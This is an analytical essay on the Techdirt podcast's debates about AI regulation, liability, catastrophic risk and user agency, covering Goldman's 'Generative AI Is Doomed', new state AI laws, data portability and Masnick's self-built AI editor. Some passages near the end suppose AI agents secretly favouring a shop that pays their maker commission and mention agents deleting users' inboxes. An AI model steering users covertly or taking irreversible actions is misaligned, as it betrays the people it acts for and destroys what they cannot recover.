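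A company without immunity isn't necessarily to blame. In *Human Problems*, Miers (2026) wrote about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming romantically attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She called the death a tragedy, but wrote in her subtitle that it was not always the technology's fault. In May 2025 a federal judge had let his mother's lawsuit proceed and accepted that the app could be a product for design-defect claims. The patient in the example might be more likely to succeed with such a claim than with one about the chatbot's words.

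### Goldman's prediction

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, came on in May 2024 to argue that regulation would kill generative AI. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI Is Doomed*, an edited version of a lecture, gives the argument in full:

1. In the 1990s, American lawmakers were optimistic about the internet and mostly left it alone. Congress passed Section 230, and in 1997 the Supreme Court gave online speech the highest level of First Amendment protection.
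2. Generative AI arrived when many people were angry at technology companies and had seen decades of films about murderous machines. Politicians were also on the lookout for partisan bias online.
3. The leading AI companies were already huge. They can afford regulation and may even want it, because it raises costs for new competitors. OpenAI has asked for more of it.
4. Generative AI has no Section 230 of its own, and courts may not fully protect its output as speech. Little therefore stops lawmakers from passing rules that are ignorant, censorial or partisan.
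5. These rules will destroy most of the benefits of generative AI, or leave the industry to a few large companies.

The 1990s were less gentle than the first premise suggests. The statute that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to send minors indecent material online, until the 1997 ruling struck that provision down. Goldman has better evidence for the wave of regulation. State legislators introduced more than 400 AI bills in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023. He also points out that the European Union's AI Act was nearly finished in 2022 before its drafters had considered generative AI.

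Some Techdirt readers thought the argument would suit any industry that wanted to avoid regulation. One commenter on *Generative AI Is Doomed* said telecoms companies could use the same words to defend charging for faster delivery.

So far, regulation has not eliminated generative AI's main uses or made them useless, though Goldman expected it to. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026).

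The new state laws are also milder than the ones he described. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027, but only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Goldman also feared laws that would dictate what chatbots say about vaccines or abortion, and none of these does.

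But two of the three laws haven't taken effect yet, and Goldman set no deadline. Goldman (2025) puts the claim more mildly in the journal version, saying regulation will "limit or even negate" the benefits. A claim about products that nobody built is hard to disprove. Better evidence for it would be companies withdrawing features from particular states and citing the law as the reason, startups closing because of compliance costs, or courts upholding rules about which political views a chatbot may express. It would count against the claim if small companies kept entering the market after the New York and Illinois laws took effect and people in those states got the same products as everyone else.

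### Who can afford the rules

Masnick shares Goldman's third premise, at least for lawsuits. In his 2023 post, he described someone suing Google over an automatically generated summary. Google could use Section 230 to get a weak case dismissed early, whereas without it Google would probably still win, but only after a longer and more expensive fight. He thought the longer fight might not matter to Google, "which has buildings full of lawyers", but would matter to almost every AI startup. Perault makes the same argument.

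It is a good argument about lawsuits, because anyone can sue a small company and a defence costs a lot even when it succeeds. It is weaker against a law like New York's, which exempts small developers. Immunity also helps large companies, which have the most users and so, other things being equal, the most people who might sue them.

Masnick and the Techdirt writer Karl Bode talked about AI at length in episode 446 (March 2026). Techdirt's *Mike & Karl Talk AI* stresses how much they agree and says both want a more thoughtful debate "without going to the extremes".

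AI companies were buying so much computer memory that prices had shot up for everyone else, and a reader accused Masnick in the comments of glossing over this. He replied that several companies make memory, that they were surely increasing production, and that past component shortages had tended not to last. Another reader, Arianity, agreed that the shortage wouldn't last forever but expected it to last longer than Masnick implied. Arianity wrote that three companies make more than 90% of the supply, that new factories take years to build, and that the manufacturers might not want to risk building them in case demand fell.

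Arianity has been more accurate so far. Eight months later, the International Energy Agency still listed memory among the shortages holding back data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Masnick didn't say how long "temporary" was, so he may still be right.

### Catastrophic risk

The podcast mostly covers harms that people have already experienced, such as false advertising, facial recognition and lost work. No episode description from March 2021 to August 2026 lists human extinction or the loss of control over AI as the episode's subject. This is weak evidence of Masnick's own view. He wrote in 2023 that the alarm over generative AI felt like "an overreaction", but he was discussing Section 230 and defamation.

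Two guests mention the subject briefly in their papers. Sharma lists rogue AI agents as a long-term threat and says that the technology doesn't exist yet. Goldman said in his lecture that generative AI "isn't autonomous at all" and that films had taught people to fear it. His claim about autonomy is out of date, since companies now sell generative models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

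People who worry about catastrophes want rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Of the four approaches that guests discussed, only Sharma's licences do much before harm occurs. Lawsuits and FTC orders come afterwards, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that its model helped someone start.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed rules for the companies building the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). These companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

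David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Goldman would recognise the complaint, and Anthropic could afford the assessments. But rules limited to the few companies training the most powerful models would cost startups little, and the waiting period would slow Anthropic down too.

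## User control: whether AI gives people more power or less

User agency is a person's ability to decide what a tool does for them, and to change the tool or leave it. A convenient tool can still reduce that agency. If a chatbot plans a holiday in ten seconds but only suggests hotels that pay its maker, the traveller has lost some say over the trip. Even someone who can pick from five chatbots has little agency if all five keep their users' data and none lets users change how it behaves.

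Masnick's interest in user agency goes back to his older argument for "protocols, not platforms". A protocol is a shared set of technical rules. Email runs on protocols, so people can change providers and still write to everyone they know. Masnick argued that social media should work the same way, with many services and filters competing on a common protocol, so that no single company could set the rules for everybody.

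He applied this to AI in a January 2026 Galaxy Brain discussion, *Grok's "Digital Undressing" Crisis and a Manifesto to Build a Better Internet*. The machine-made transcript has no speaker labels, but the speaker identifies himself as the writer of the protocols paper and a board member of Bluesky, which the paper helped inspire. He wanted to avoid "giant centralized systems that will continually manipulate things". He also thought people should plan for this while AI is young, rather than go back and fix it later, as they are having to do with social media.

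### AI as an editor

Nathan Baschez came on episode 400, Techdirt's *AI As A Tool For Writing, Not A Replacement*, because Masnick had written about using Baschez's word processor, Lex, which has AI features. In that Techdirt post, from April 2024, Masnick described roughly this procedure:

1. He writes the draft himself. Lex can write the next paragraph for him, but he has never used that feature.
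2. He asks the AI to score the draft from 0 to 3 on six points, including the opening, the strength of the argument and the humour, and to suggest improvements wherever it gives a 0 or 1. He doesn't care much about humour or whether the piece might go viral. Those two are partly there to check that the AI is willing to give low marks.
3. He asks which points are weakest, which might upset readers and what is missing.
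4. He sometimes asks for other headlines, and he runs grammar and readability checks.
5. He takes or rejects the suggestions, and a human editor reviews the article.

Masnick rejects many of Lex's suggestions, but not all. One article opened with wording close to Lex's, and a later headline, "Universal Music's Copyright Claim: 99 Problems And Fair Use Ain't One", came entirely from Lex. Masnick disclosed both cases.

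By August 2026, he had left Lex, whose makers seemed to have moved on to other projects. According to a later Techdirt post, he had built an editor into a task manager that he made with an AI coding tool and now hosts himself. The editor compares his draft with his sources and flags where he may have been unfair to them. One part only looks for holes in his argument. He planned to remove a feature that wrote outlines because he rarely used it.

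Masnick says he has "total control" over this editor. He controls its features, but by default it sends his drafts to Claude models, and Anthropic can raise their price or withdraw them. He also runs Gemma 4, a Google model, on his own machine, and finds it good on straightforward articles but less reliable on complicated arguments. Nobody can take away his downloaded copy, and because the editor works with any model, he can stop using Anthropic's models without losing the rest of what he built.

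He also says the editor is "trained" on his writing. When readers asked whether he meant a model trained only on his work, he replied that his archive has 53,000 posts, which didn't answer the question. An earlier Techdirt post describes a test in which he asked AI to write a whole article, giving the model ten of his favourite pieces and a style guide that other models had drawn up from his work. Supplying text this way doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so if the new editor works similarly, it isn't trained on his writing in the usual sense. That would be better for his independence, because he could give the same style guide to any company's model.

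One reader objected that AI editors push everyone towards the same bland prose. Masnick answered that he has told his AI editor to leave his style alone. He also said that articles reviewed by AI got better reactions, though he gave no figures.

His experience is good evidence that AI can increase one person's agency. But he has written about technology for 29 years and enjoys building his own tools. Most people change little about the assistant they use, so they depend much more on what its maker allows.

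### Taking a year of conversations elsewhere

Chris Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes data portability, the ability to move one's data between services in a usable form. He was a guest on episode 427, and Techdirt's introduction to it, *Why Data Portability Is Crucial For The AI Future*, praised an article he had just published. In *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, Riley (2025) points out that people increasingly use AI for companionship, therapy and organising their lives. Assistants get more useful as they learn about a person. In August 2025, Riley saw no significant lock-in yet, but no easy way to move personal data between assistants either. He expected switching to become less and less appealing if people had to start again with an assistant that knew nothing about them.

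*The Memory Wars* (2025) uses the term "Network Effect 2.0" for people staying on a service because it remembers so much about them, rather than because their friends are there, as in an ordinary network effect.

Suppose a woman has used one assistant for a year. It has helped her manage a long illness, draft emails at work and decide what to do about her brother's drinking. Now she wants to switch to another company's assistant. Under Riley's principles, she could download her data or have the old company send it straight to the new one. The data would include everything she had typed, the assistant's replies, the company's records of her activity, and personal data the company had obtained elsewhere and used to tailor the service to her.

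She couldn't take the model, or any data the company had combined with other users' data. The new assistant would have her whole history but still answer differently, because it would use a different model. It is less clear whether she could take the company's conclusions about her, such as a stored note that she gets anxious before hospital appointments. Riley's definition of personal data doesn't mention such inferences, but his principles cover personal data used to customise the service, so the note probably counts. She could also ask the old assistant to summarise the information it has about her and paste the summary into the new one. This is easy, but she couldn't tell what the summary had left out.

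When a user moves her data to another company, the old company keeps its copy until she gets it removed. If the old company has trained a model on her conversations, deleting them leaves what Tiffany Li called an "algorithmic shadow". Riley treats deletion as a separate right and calls the problem of extracting one person's data from bulk training sets "intractable".

The transfer itself creates privacy risks, and her brother hasn't agreed to it. For a while, two companies have her medical worries on file. Anyone who breaks into her account can export the whole year's history at once, and a dishonest startup could offer a free assistant just to get people to import their histories. Riley wants both companies to vet each other's security and check that the request really comes from the user. This is sensible, but it also gives the old company a legitimate-sounding reason to refuse transfers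 to a rival. An outside body could set the vetting rules, though Riley's principles don't require one.

Riley would start with conversation histories. His organisation has already helped one of its affiliates, the AI company Inflection, let users download theirs. He would rather release working tools quickly than settle every detail first, and he says his principles mostly continue what companies already do. But companies are open now because it suits them. Riley expects that these expensive services will eventually have to make money, and companies would then be most tempted to make leaving harder. They may drop the tools at that point unless a law requires them. Riley notes that data protection and competition laws in some places already require portability.

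### Duck.ai and resonant computing

Another way to avoid lock-in is to give the AI company less data. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, appeared on the podcast in October 2025 to discuss its chat service, Duck.ai, which passes questions to other companies' models without revealing who asked. Techdirt presented it as an attempt to give users more control in a field that a few giant firms dominate. LWN's *Security quotes of the week* includes a passage about another DuckDuckGo feature, which lets people edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts.

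With a service like this, the woman in the example would have less to move and less to fear from a leak. She might also have to explain her illness again in every new conversation. Riley's approach lets people use an assistant that knows them well and still leave it, but it creates more copies of their secrets. Duck.ai relies on other companies' models, so its users can choose among them but can't stop a supplier from changing one.

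The Resonant Computing Manifesto is broader. It came out on 5 December 2025, the same day as Techdirt's episode of the same name with its main organiser, Alex Komoroske. Its 15 listed drafters, including Masnick, argue that software companies once had to build for the average user, whereas AI lets software adapt to each person (Resonant Computing, 2025). This could give people tools that fit their lives, or feeds that are even better at keeping them looking at a screen.

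The manifesto sets out five principles. Software should be private, with people as the main stewards of their own data, and dedicated, working only for its user. The digital world should be plural, with no single company in control. Software should also be adaptable to each person's needs, and prosocial, helping people connect and cooperate. "Dedicated" is probably the hardest for companies to accept, because an assistant that earned money by steering its users towards advertisers would violate it.

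The drafters softened the first principle of *The Resonant Computing Manifesto*. A stricter wording posted on Google Groups required users to "stay in full control" of their data. One drafter explained on Galaxy Brain that people had objected that data often belongs to several parties. The woman's conversations about her brother are a good example, because giving her "full control" of them would leave him with none.

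Galaxy Brain's host, Charlie Warzel, liked the manifesto but was uneasy about personalisation, which in his experience had often been part of the problem. A guest replied that real personalisation is in the user's interest and under the user's control. That explains what the drafters want, but not why a company that depends on advertising would provide it. Warzel also read out a criticism from Bluesky that the manifesto avoids the root cause, political power. One of the guests said that several of them were working on structural changes, such as a decentralized security model, and that it would help if more product managers asked whether their products were resonant. That might help, but the manifesto has no way of holding its signatories to their promises, and product managers' bonuses may depend on other goals.

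### Masnick and Komaitis

Konstantinos Komaitis signed the manifesto, so he and Masnick presumably want similar things from technology. But Techdirt's *Does AI Remove Or Provide User Agency?*, which introduced episode 442 in February 2026, says they "didn't entirely agree" about whether AI tools are good or bad for user agency. Their writing gives a fair idea of where they differ.

Masnick is more optimistic. When a reader called AI a fascist project, he replied in the Techdirt comments that people could use it to "break free of giant tech companies". He mainly cites his own experience. When he doesn't like how a feature works, he tells an AI to change it, and he has become less interested in software that other people make.

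Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and positive liberty, or the capacity to act for oneself. He thinks the early internet gave people both, but that the big platforms eroded them by using algorithms to decide what people saw. As his title suggests, he doesn't expect AI alone to restore them.

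Masnick and Komaitis could both be right, because Masnick describes what a capable person can do with AI and Komaitis describes the system most people will live with. In Berlin's terms, Masnick's editor has given him more positive liberty, while his reliance on Anthropic's models leaves him open to interference.

Agents that act without asking at each step are a harder case for Masnick. His AI editor only makes suggestions, he decides on each one, and a colleague reads the article before it is published. His experience with it is little evidence of how much control people would have over software that spends money or deletes things by itself. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) criticize policymakers for treating AI as just another kind of software, like social media or cloud computing. They think agents are changing the rules of an internet that was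 built for people to act for themselves.

Masnick's side of the argument still has considerable merit. A man who tells an agent to buy him a washing machine for under $700 and cancel three subscriptions has chosen the goal and the budget. Asking him to approve forty separate clicks wouldn't give him much more control, since he would probably stop reading after the first few. The agent might also get through cancellation pages that he would find too tedious. Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that platforms restrict people's liberty when they arbitrarily block such agents. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer uses a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity to ask whether platforms' own rules or open protocols will govern agents. Masnick earlier raised the same question about social media.

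But the man sees only the machine the agent bought, not the ones it passed over, and if the agent's maker earns a commission from one shop, he may never find out. Nottingham (2026) points out in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* that people tend to assume "their" agent works only for them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents run by the big platforms to increase surveillance and lock-in. They want people to control their own "agent advocates", which would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, as well as common standards and market regulation. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to ask whether AI agents should have to put their users first.

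Even honest agents make mistakes. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Palfrey, 2026) mentions deleted inboxes among the consequences of giving agents more access. A user who can return an unwanted washing machine may not be able to recover ten years of deleted email.

So it matters less whether he approves every step than whether he can set limits in advance, see what the agent did, undo it and switch to another agent. Only actions he can't undo are worth interrupting him for. An agent that met these conditions would probably increase the man's agency, but one that secretly favoured a particular shop would reduce it, even if it saved him an afternoon.

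### Whether cheaper computing spreads control

Agents that people control themselves need hardware to run on. In November 2023, Masnick interviewed Jonathan Ross, then the head of Groq, which designs chips for running trained models very quickly. (Grok is Elon Musk's chatbot.) The episode was about what much faster AI would change, but there is no public transcript of Ross's predictions.

Cheaper computing could give more people control over AI through open-weight models, which anyone can download. If running a good one cost very little, a small company could offer an assistant without depending on OpenAI or Google, and more people could run their own. But lower costs help the largest companies too, and people who rent a fast chip in a data centre still depend on its owner. Someone also still has to pay to train the models. Masnick's local model, for instance, is available because Google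 chose to release it.

His experience with Gemma suggests that quality matters at least as much as price. He can already run Gemma himself, but he still defaults to Claude. Cheaper hardware would help if it let him run a larger model at home, but somebody would still have to train that model and release it for free.

In December 2025, Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and Ross and other members of his team went to work there. The licence was non-exclusive, and Groq said it would remain independent and keep its cloud service running. Nvidia may be able to get Groq's technology to far more people than Groq could have, but it now employs the founder of a company that was trying to give those people an alternative to Nvidia.
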